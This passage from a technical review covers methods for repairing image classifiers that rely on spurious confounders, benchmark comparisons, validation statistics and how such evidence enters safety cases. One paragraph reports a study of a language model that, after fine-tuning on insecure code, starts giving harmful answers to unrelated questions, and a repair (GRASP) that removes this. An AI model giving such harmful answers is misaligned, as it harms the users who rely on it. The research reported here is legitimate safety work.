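where ∇f(a) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activations. If the output is 2a₁ + 3a₂ and v is (0, 1), the gradient along v is 3 and the penalty is 9λ, so training reduces the weight on the second neuron. The developer can restrict the penalty to one class, which leaves the digital clocks alone. The layers up to the one where the developer measured v have to stay frozen, or v would stop pointing at the confounder.

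This method can also fail if the vector is wrong. If v is estimated as (0.6, 0.8), training could change the output to 2a₁ − 1.5a₂. The gradient along v is then 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the penalty is zero, but the confounder now pushes the model toward the opposite answer.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC in *From Hope to Safety* (2024) and compared it with the older repairs. In one test, they hid a message in skin images from a single class by changing the last digits of the pixel values. The change covers the whole image but is hardly visible. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy when every test image contains the message.

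| Repair | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% / 34.9% | 81.8% / 56.8% | 84.2% / 62.9% |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 76.7% / 42.8% | 78.7% / 61.1% | 83.1% / 68.7% |
| P-ClArC | 75.1% / 49.0% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3% / 57.0% | 78.5% / 71.2% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

RR-ClArC helped most on the affected images, but it lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2 to 6 points. P-ClArC made EfficientNet-B0 useless, but on hand X-rays with added brightness, it raised VGG-16's accuracy on affected images from 49.8% to 77.4% without lowering it on clean ones. A developer therefore can't tell in advance whether P-ClArC will be safe. The penalty on marked pixels did better when the confounder had a clear location. When the confounder was a shirt collar in celebrity photographs, the penalty raised ResNet-18's accuracy on affected images from 58.3% to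 74.7%, almost as much as RR-ClArC.

Vector quality mattered a great deal. In VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues compared each vector with the average change in activations when they added the confounder. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, pattern vectors scored over 0.9 and vectors from linear classifiers scored below 0.6.

### Turning counterfactuals into training data

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses counterfactual images to fill the small groups. Given a healthy scan from hospital A and a model that relies on tint, the counterfactual generator turns the scan purple without changing the cells. A pathologist, the "teacher", sees that the tissue is still healthy. The developer then adds the purple scan to the training data with the label "healthy", in the group that had only ten scans. If the generator had changed the cells so that the tissue looked cancerous, the developer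 would discard the image. After going through the whole dataset, the developer retrains the model and can repeat the process.

CFKD doesn't require the teacher to know what the confounder is, or anyone to label groups. It can also create examples for a group that has none, whereas DFR and group DRO need some from every group. However, it requires a good image generator and a lot of checking. With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 scans, a pathologist would have to make 4,000 judgements, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each.

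Validation accuracy can be high even when a model relies on a shortcut, so Bender and colleagues choose among versions of the repaired model by feedback accuracy. This is the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the right answer has changed. If the teacher rejected 95 of 100 counterfactuals because they changed only the tint, feedback accuracy would be 5%. It should rise as the model relies more on the cells.

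| Repair | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| New or rebalanced data | Enough examples of every group | Whenever the developer can get them |
| DFR | A balanced set that the model hasn't trained on | A quick repair is enough and every group has at least dozens of spare examples |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all examples | The smallest groups have hundreds of examples |
| Penalty on marked pixels | A mask for each affected image | The confounder has its own place in the image |
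| P-ClArC | Some examples labelled for the confounder | Computing time is short and a test shows no harm to clean cases |
| RR-ClArC | The same labels and a search over settings | The confounder is diffuse, or is legitimate evidence for other classes |
| CFKD | An image generator and an expert | Nobody has labelled the confounder, or a group is empty |

### Five repairs in nine set-ups

Delzer and Bender tested five of these repairs under conditions that resemble the 1,000 scans. They used five data sources: the artificial squares, smiles with a watermark, blond hair with gender as the confounder, the Camelyon17 tissue images, and the ovarian follicles. The follicle dataset has 1,507 images, with 93 training images in its smallest group. They made two versions of each of the other datasets, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the groups had the same proportions as in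 the 1,000 scans. In the asymmetric version, the confounder was evenly split in one class and almost absent from the other, so the groups made up 25%, 25%, 49% and 1% of the images. Each 1% group had eight training images and two validation images.

The researchers trained one network for each set-up and applied every repair to that network. They gave every method except CFKD the true group labels. The table shows average-group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on the test images.

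| Set-up | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
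| Smiles, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
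| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the best average-group accuracy in six of the nine set-ups and the second best in two more. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it was best in four set-ups and RR-ClArC was best in three. On symmetric Camelyon17, where the uncorrected model had 99% validation accuracy, RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 68.7%, but the corrected model still misclassified almost a third of that group.

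On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average-group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but they point out that judging such images takes expertise in tissue samples. A hospital that adopted CFKD because of its good average record could therefore make its model worse without knowing why.

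The methods that look inside the network or generate counterfactuals mostly beat DFR and group DRO. The exceptions were the asymmetric Camelyon17 images and, in part, the follicles, where DFR had the best worst-group accuracy. DFR had 372 images for refitting in the follicle set-up but only 32 in each of the others. In most of those, the network already classified all 32 correctly, so DFR had almost nothing to correct.

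### When nobody has labelled the groups

A developer rarely has true group labels, so the researchers repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps. SpRAy gave no usable labels in four set-ups: asymmetric smiles, both versions of blond hair, and symmetric Camelyon17. (One sentence in the paper names the symmetric smiles instead, but the tables of results and label quality both show that the asymmetric ones were missing.)

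Even where SpRAy gave usable labels, they could be poor. In the symmetric smiles, only 20% of the 30 images it assigned to one of the small groups had the right confounder label. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand while looking at plots. They knew which confounder to look for, which a real developer might not.

SpRAy also found unplanned confounders. Some Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in the sample these all happened to show healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar and missed the colour. This is a nuisance in an experiment but would be useful in practice, because a repair aimed at the colour would not correct the model's reliance on the bar.

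The poorer labels usually made the repairs less effective. On the follicles, RR-ClArC's average-group accuracy fell from 79.8% with true labels to 68.8% with the poorer labels, which is below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. But on the symmetric squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, it rose from 79.6% with true labels to 86.8% with SpRAy's labels. This increase is more likely due to how the researchers had to choose among versions of each repaired model, because label errors can't explain it.

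### What two validation images can tell

Most repairs have settings, such as the layer to change or the strength of a penalty. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the version with the highest average-group accuracy on the validation images. Accuracy in the small groups was measured on two images.

If a group has only two images and the model's true accuracy in that group is p, the model gets both right with probability p². Even at an accuracy of 16%, this happens about one time in 40. When the model gets both right, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its accuracy therefore runs from 16% to 100%.

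| Correct answers | 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

Accuracy measured on only two images can be misleading, as the uncorrected model for symmetric Camelyon17 shows. Its only two errors on the 200 validation images were in the same small group, so it classified both images in the other small group correctly. On the test images, its accuracy was 9.2% in the worst group. If it was nearly perfect in the large groups, the reported average implies about 12% accuracy in the remaining group. A model with 12% accuracy would classify two out of two images correctly only 1.4% of the time. However, the researchers chose the version with the highest validation accuracy from up to 300 stages of training, which made a lucky result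 much more likely.

Trying many settings has the same effect. If a developer tries 50 versions that are all 50% accurate in both small groups, each has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images right. If the results were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one version would get all four right. A sound version with 90% accuracy in both groups would do so only 66% of the time, so the developer could easily choose a bad version instead.

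This seems to have happened in the experiments. For P-ClArC on asymmetric blond hair, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. On the follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC had an average-group test accuracy of 76.6%, while a version that differed only in the type of concept vector had 81.1%. RR-ClArC was the most vulnerable to this problem, because it has many settings and small changes to them had large effects. Group DRO and DFR have few settings to search, which probably made their results steadier.

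A developer with so few examples can reduce the problem by choosing most settings in advance. Cross-validation also helps by repeating the training with a different part of the data held back each time, so that each of the ten examples in a small group counts once towards the estimate. Even ten correct answers out of ten would leave a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 69% to 100%. Editing images from the large groups can supply more validation examples, if somebody checks the edits.

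### How far to trust the ranking

Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a model that they had trained on a balanced version of each dataset. This made it practical to collect thousands of judgements and to repeat them, but it also favoured CFKD in an important way, by giving it indirect access to balanced data that the other methods never had. A pathologist might judge better or worse than this model, and would certainly be slower.

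DFR's inventors recommend refitting on held-out data, but the researchers took the balanced set from images the network had already trained on, so that every method would start from the same network and data. They acknowledge that this probably weakened DFR. They also applied group DRO to a finished network, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

There is also a conflict of interest. Bender helped introduce CFKD in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, and Delzer worked with him on the 2025 extension. This doesn't invalidate the results, and the paper reports CFKD's failure openly, but nobody independent of the method has yet confirmed its lead. Other choices worked against CFKD, which received no group labels and much less tuning than P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

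Most of the test sets were large. With 1,700 Camelyon17 images in each group, a worst-group accuracy of 68.7% has a margin of error of about 2 points from the choice of test images alone. The follicle test set had only about 150 images, with roughly a dozen in the smallest group, which may be why four methods tied at 66.7%. The researchers started from a single network per set-up, so the results don't show how much the ranking would change with another training run. All the networks were ResNet-18s, and each task had two classes and one designated confounder.

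Repair methods have done less well in other comparisons. Delzer and Bender cite several independent benchmarks, including one by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which ordinary training sometimes matches or beats the specialised methods. These benchmarks don't include CFKD or RR-ClArC. The strength of the correlation may explain part of the disagreement, since a confounder that matches the class in 98% of images can harm ordinary training much more than a weaker one. The baselines may also matter, because in the nine set-ups the researchers chose the uncorrected models by overall validation accuracy and most of the repaired ones by group accuracy. A developer should therefore compare repairs with ordinary training, using the same data, the same amount of tuning and the same rule for choosing the final version.

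### Repairs from 2026

Some newer methods need less data or fewer labels. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that repairs a network using a handful of image pairs, each with an affected image and a cleaned copy. The method uses attributions to find the layer most responsible for the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. It then slightly changes that layer's weights so that the affected image produces nearly the same activations as the clean one.

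They tested this on the skin images in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. Repairing the model with ten cleaned images reduced its accuracy on benign lesions with a patch from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on those without one barely changed, from 61.5% to 61.0%. The gap shrank from 26 percentage points to 1.5. The repair removed most of the accuracy the model had gained from the patches, but didn't make it better at recognising benign lesions. These figures don't cover the more dangerous case of a patch beside a malignant lesion.

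A repair can narrow the accuracy gap between images with and without a confounding pattern by making the model worse on both. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, a network was 94.4% accurate on ordinary images of one class and 100% accurate on those with the confounding pattern. P-ClArC reduced the gap from 5.6 points to 0.2, but only because accuracy fell to about 17% on both kinds of image.

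For language models, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a repair called GRASP that needs no labels. Their main example is a model that learns to write insecure code and, as a side effect, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples all share a malicious style, which the model picks up along with the task. GRASP trains the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest direction in each layer's weight changes, described by two vectors u and v of length 1. It then starts again from the original model and removes that direction from every update G:

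G′ = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ.

P-ClArC erases a concept from the activations, whereas GRASP leaves what the model has already learned about it intact and only stops training from adding more. After ordinary training, 4.0% of coherent responses to general questions were misaligned, and GRASP reduced this to zero. The model still wrote insecure code, the task it was meant to learn, in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training. A version that used labelled examples to find the direction had a misalignment rate of 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, so further training can undo a repair that initially looked successful. GRASP assumes that the unwanted trait dominates the weight changes. If the task dominated them instead, GRASP would remove part of the task, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction first.

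*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) also avoids group labels. It uses several sources outside the model to propose ways of dividing each class, then tests the model to see whether each division reflects a bias. It reports higher worst-group accuracy on images, text, speech and medical scans.

### Why one repair can expose another shortcut

A model often has several shortcuts, and removing one can make some groups worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a simple model in which every feature votes for or against the right answer. If a feature agrees with the answer in a share p of the training data, the strength of its vote is

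s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the visible cells match the diagnosis in 95% of scans, the tint in 98% and a pathologist's pen marks in 90%, and the model gives them weights of 2.9, 3.9 and 2.2. In scans where only the tint is misleading, the total is 2.9 + 2.2 − 3.9 = 1.2, which is positive, so the model is right. If the developer removes only the pen marks' influence, the total becomes 2.9 − 3.9 = −1.0 and the model is wrong. The pen marks were a shortcut, but they had been offsetting the tint, which is a stronger shortcut.

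Removing the tint's influence instead would fix every group in which the cells are informative, because the total stays positive even when the pen marks are misleading (2.9 − 2.2 = 0.7). In this model, the developer should therefore start with the strongest shortcut and can stop once the real evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as the developer removes more shortcuts, although accuracy in some groups can fall. The proof covers simple linear classifiers, but deep networks in the experiments showed the same pattern.

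The same theory shows how many wrong edits a repair based on edited images can tolerate. Suppose the developer retrains on scans with randomised tints, but some edits also changed the cells, making the labels wrong. While the model still uses the pen marks, it will continue to classify every group correctly only if fewer than about 5.6% of the accepted edits are wrong. If the edits also randomised the pen marks, the limit would be 50%. This limit matters for CFKD too, because CFKD depends on a teacher's judgement of generated images.

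Alavi turned the theory into a repair procedure called PEEL, which proposes edits, has a person audit a random sample of them, and retrains the model on the kinds of edits that pass. On two standard benchmarks, a version of PEEL with exact, ready-made edits beat methods that use group labels. With edits generated entirely by a program, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

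### Criteria for accepting a repair

A developer should set the criteria before trying any repairs. Otherwise, it is tempting to choose whichever measure makes the favoured repair look good.

In every group, the lower end of the confidence interval for the repaired model's accuracy should meet a set minimum. If the minimum is 90%, a group with 36 test examples passes only if the model gets all of them right. Checking several groups requires wider intervals. With four groups and separate 95% intervals, the chance that every interval contains its group's true accuracy is only about 81%. Using 98.75% intervals raises it to at least 95%. None of the 45 repaired models in the nine set-ups would meet a 90% minimum, because the highest worst-group accuracy was 88.3%. A lower minimum may be reasonable for some uses, but the developer has to justify it by the harm the remaining errors would cause.

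The model should also pass at a site that played no part in the repair, because a repair that removed one hospital's tint may not work on a third hospital's. Camelyon17 contains images from hospitals that the comparison left out, so this test would have been possible there. The external site also needs enough examples in each group.

To check for new shortcuts, the developer should repeat the search on the repaired model with new heatmaps, clusters and edits. The developer should also measure accuracy for combinations of the known confounders, such as misleading tint with helpful pen marks. The Reveal2Revise experiments with the vision transformer showed that checking only the quantity the repair was designed to reduce isn't enough.

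Finally, the repair must not unacceptably reduce accuracy on clean cases, the ones without the confounder. The developer can run the old and new models on the same images and count the cases where only one of them is right. If that happens on 6% of images, it takes about 2,300 images to measure the change in accuracy to within 1 percentage point. Testing each model on a separate set would take about 6,900 images per set if both models were about 90% accurate. Some loss may be unavoidable because part of the old accuracy came from the shortcut, so the comparison should use cases in which the confounder is absent or carries no information about the answer.

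If a group has too few examples, the repair remains unproven for that group, however good the other results are. The developer then has to collect more examples or exclude those cases from the system's intended use.

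## What a repaired model contributes to a safety case

Suppose the repaired tissue classifier meets the developer's criteria and is at least 90% accurate in each of the four groups. Its error rate in use is

error in use = Σ (share of scans from group g) × (error rate in group g),

where the sum covers all the groups. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the model will err on at most 10% of scans however the mix of hospitals and diagnoses changes. The tint-based model had no such limit, and its error rate went from 2% to 50% when the mix changed. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports a remark by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich that explains why this matters: machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

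The limit is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. It covers only the four groups, not a third hospital with a different tint. The remaining errors may come from wrong labels, rare tumours or a shortcut that nobody has found. Whether a 10% error rate is acceptable also depends on what happens to the patients. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates.

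### 97% accuracy and one failure in a billion

A National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a 2019 image classifier on ImageNet with an error rate of one in a billion, which the committee calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close this gap alone. The 97.0% figure counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

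The bigger problem is that the two figures have different units. The ImageNet figure is a rate per image, while safety engineers usually state the failure rate of a critical subsystem per hour of operation. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and a model with 97% accuracy would get 3,240 of them wrong. Even a model that misclassified one image in a billion would make a mistake about every 9,300 hours, which is over 100,000 times as often as once in a billion hours.

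Most errors on single images do no harm. If a car's camera model misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next, it detects her a thirtieth of a second late. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show how to turn a limit on the car's errors per mile into a requirement for the model's accuracy per image, using stop signs as an example. They start with the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs along those miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then use that chance, the camera's frame rate, the car's braking distance and the way its software combines successive images to work out that the model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of one.

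A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes almost six seconds to cover 80 metres and records about 170 images in that time. If the misses were scattered at random, the car would almost never miss a sign completely. But a model could also detect 19 out of 20 signs in every image and never detect the twentieth, perhaps because that sign lacks a feature the model relies on. Its average score over all images would still be 95%. The requirement therefore has to hold for each sign, or at least each kind of sign, for the same reason that a medical model has to pass in each group.

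A system can also be safer than its parts. Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) each miss 3% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle 0.03³ = 0.0027% of the time. But if one miss in ten has a cause that affects all three, such as heavy snow, they all fail together at least 0.3% of the time, about 110 times as often. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes this kind of calculation part of the safety case. It connects a target for the system with a target for the model by using fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of component failures that would make the whole system fail.

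The one-in-a-billion target applies to single subsystems whose failure could be catastrophic, and few whole systems need to meet it. The National Academies count aircraft among the most dependable systems ever built, and the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, or about one in nine million. Standards also vary by use. A flight-control computer has to meet a much stricter standard than a traffic light, and a classifier whose answers a pathologist reviews may justify another standard. So the gap between 97.0% and 99.9999999% doesn't measure how far a particular model is from being safe enough. The committee is still right that, for the most critical functions, the rest of the system has to compensate for the model's errors.

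### Why testing alone can't settle it

Testing can put an upper limit on a failure rate, but low rates need enormous amounts of it. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n.

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a developer therefore needs about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single system would take about 340,000 years to run that long, and ten thousand systems running day and night would take 34 years. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Modest targets are feasible. For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, a hundred systems could finish the test in about four months.

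The calculation assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A repair changes the model, so the old version's failure-free hours no longer count directly. The developer can argue that some of those hours are still relevant, for example because the repair changed only the last layer, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use. For the strictest targets, manufacturers can't do this with operating hours, because they could accumulate enough hours only after release. A thorough search that finds no shortcuts can't substitute for those hours, because it is a different kind of evidence from finding no failures.

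Each hour of operation is a trial of the event that matters, so the number of failure-free hours limits how often that event occurs. A search for shortcuts has no comparable count. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a shortcut remains. If the search would find it 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If the search would find a shortcut only 20% of the time, the chance that one remains is still 44%. Developers can measure this detection rate for confounders they plant themselves, but not for ones they haven't thought of, and Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations did much worse when nobody suspected the confounder. The 17% and 44% figures also don't measure how often the system would fail. A remaining shortcut might cause an error every day or never, and a model with no shortcuts can still make mistakes.

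The National Academies committee similarly describes explanations as "data debuggers", tools for finding and repairing spurious correlations, and notes that they are as labour-intensive as ordinary debuggers. A developer who stops finding spurious correlations hasn't shown that the model has none, just as a programmer who stops finding bugs hasn't shown that the program is free of them. For safety-critical systems, the committee would like a guarantee that everything a model has learned has a causal basis. Methods for learning causal relationships exist, but they often need data from controlled interventions, which may be hard to get in safety-critical settings. The committee therefore calls for research on practical ways to prevent, or at least detect, non-causal learning, and on more scalable explanations.

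### Where the evidence goes

A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. Another symbol marks a claim as undeveloped, meaning that its support is still missing, so reviewers don't have to infer where the gaps are.

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building the part of the safety case that concerns the model. It has six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument. Work on shortcuts can supply evidence for all six, although none is specifically about explanations.

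| AMLAS stage | What the developer has to establish | What work on shortcuts can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements fall to the model, and where it will operate | Confounders that are likely to vary across the operational domain |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | A minimum accuracy for each group |
| 3. Data | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | A table of groups and an audit of the metadata |
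| 4. Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and training method | A record of each repair and every setting tried |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its targets on data the development team hasn't used | Tests that add and remove each suspected confounder |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still meets its targets inside the real system | Monitoring of known confounders |

A developer could complete the data stage without noticing the problem in the 1,000 scans, just as they could using the separate measures of balance in ISO/IEC 5259. The scans include enough examples of each class, which is what AMLAS typically means by balance, and each class includes both hospitals, which satisfies its definition of completeness. But AMLAS also requires the developer to justify why the data are sufficient, and a reviewer who knows about shortcuts could reject that justification.

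The number of conditions grows quickly. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues propose six features that could affect the model: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. Measuring 90% accuracy to within 5 points would take 138 test images per combination, or about 238,000 in total. These features describe only how hard the sign is to see, so a confounder such as a line painted on the road beside every stop sign would have to be added to the list.

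Engineers often compress a model to deploy it on smaller hardware, storing its weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification tests on that hardware. For a repaired model, those tests should include the model's accuracy on each group.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), by Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, uses explanations as evidence in a safety argument for a model that helps clinicians decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. Nobody can write down the right decision for every patient in advance, so testers have no full specification to check the model against. But explanations let clinicians examine whether the model relies on measurements that make medical sense. Jia and colleagues leave some of the argument's claims undeveloped, and they conclude that explanations are valuable for assurance but not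 sufficient.

When a safety case uses explanations as evidence, it also needs to claim that they are faithful to the model and support that claim with tests on edited inputs. Otherwise, the safety case presents a reassuring heatmap as if it were a measurement.

### One claim and its gaps

Suppose the developer of the tissue classifier wants to claim that it detects at least 90% of cancers at hospitals A and B, and will keep doing so in routine use with pathologists reviewing its answers. The figures in this example are invented.

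| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The tint has no important effect | Recolouring 300 scans from each hospital to match the other changes no decisions, so the true rate of change is below about 1% at each | Recolouring may not reproduce every difference between the scanners |
| The model detects enough cancers at each hospital | It detects 283 of 300 at each, and both lower confidence limits are above 90% | The result doesn't extend to other hospitals |
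| No other shortcut matters | Clusters, heatmaps and edits reveal none, and the same search finds a planted marker | Undeveloped, because the search's chance of finding an unsuspected confounder is unknown |
| Scans in routine use resemble the test scans | The hospitals' records of patients and equipment | Undeveloped until the system is in use |
| Pathologists catch enough of the missed cancers | None yet | Undeveloped until a trial includes cases where the model is wrong |

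Explanations probably helped the developer discover the tint, but once the developer knows about it, recolouring and the results for each hospital provide most of the evidence. Explanations matter most to the claim that no other shortcut exists, which is the hardest to support. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US systems-engineering research centre, recommends tests designed to disprove safety assumptions. The developer could ask a separate team to try to make the classifier fail, which might reveal a real fault. If the team makes a serious attempt and finds none, the claim is somewhat stronger, though still not quantified.

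Even with every gap closed, the safety case would still need to show why missing up to 10% of cancers is tolerable. The obvious comparison is with the share that pathologists miss without the model.

### Whether assurance needs explanations at all

Researchers disagree about how much explanations should count. Those who consider them necessary point out that test scores don't show why a model succeeds. DeGrave and colleagues needed explanations and edited images to learn what their COVID-19 model was using. The National Academies want models to include a way to explain their outputs, so that engineers can look for shortcuts during validation, and they also want tests that change backgrounds and other irrelevant inputs. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explanations part of the safety work for clinical software in Britain's National Health Service.

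Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians trustworthy explanations of decisions about individual patients. They would rely on rigorous validation instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) cautions regulators against requiring explanations that a second program produces after the fact, because the opaque model still makes the decision. Babic, Gerke and colleagues call what users get from these explanations "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. A milder survey from 2020, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, accepts that explanations may be needed where errors have serious consequences,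 but says that their benefits still have to be proven in practice.

Later evidence supports much of this criticism. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps offset only a small part of the harm from biased models. But validation can also miss a shortcut if it works at every participating site, as with chest drains. When a model does fail at a new site, the developer can't tell from the score alone what to fix.

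In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for avoiding the problem in high-stakes decisions by using models that people can understand directly. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the opaque model unnecessary, and one that doesn't match is wrong for some inputs. In the earlier ruler model, anyone who reads "2 × lesion + 3 × ruler" can see the shortcut without a heatmap and remove it by deleting the ruler term.

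Interpretable models work best when the inputs already have a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. With images, a model first has to compute something like "lesion irregularity" from the pixels, and that calculation can depend on a ruler or a tint in the image even if the final formula looks sensible. Babic and colleagues note that opaque models may perform better in tasks such as image recognition. Defenders of interpretable models have replied that a model that is slightly less accurate on a test may still lead to better treatment if clinicians understand it and so use it better. That is plausible, but it has to be tested for each system, with the people who will use it.

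Much of the dispute arises because people have different uses in mind. Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with a clinician who has one patient and one heatmap, and the evidence supports their view of that case. An engineer auditing a model can look at thousands of explanations and test each suspicion by editing inputs, so a misleading explanation wastes time but needn't lead to a wrong conclusion. A developer of a model with a few dozen meaningful inputs should try an interpretable model first, since it may be nearly as accurate and is much easier to audit. The model still needs to be validated in all of these cases.

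### What the rest of the system has to provide

AMLAS covers only the model. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, York's eight-stage guidance for the whole system. *Safety*, a textbook chapter, recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing the system to cope with its errors.

A model can report its uncertainty so that, when it is unsure, a car can slow down or a hospital can send the case to a specialist. These reports must be calibrated, meaning that answers given a 98% probability are right 98% of the time. A model that relies on a shortcut can still be calibrated. Of the 500 purple scans in the two-hospital example, 490 are cancerous, so a tint-based model that gives each of them a 98% chance of cancer is perfectly calibrated on those scans, but it gives the same 98% to all ten of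 hospital B's healthy patients. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Its standard guarantee is also only an average over all cases, and it assumes that the cases in use resemble the calibration data. Developers should therefore check calibration in each group, and again after a repair.

The system also needs to recognise inputs that the model wasn't built for. The National Academies explain that this is difficult because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so something new can look familiar if it differs in a way the network ignores. A model that relies on the tint might treat a scan of an unknown kind of tumour as an ordinary purple scan. Some repairs could make detection harder. P-ClArC gives every image the same value along the tint direction, so a detector that reads the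 activations after that point might miss a third hospital's unusual colours. A detector that uses the original image and its metadata would be safer. Either way, the developer can test the detector only on the kinds of novelty that somebody has thought of. The committee notes that nobody can check before deployment whether these represent the inputs the system will receive.

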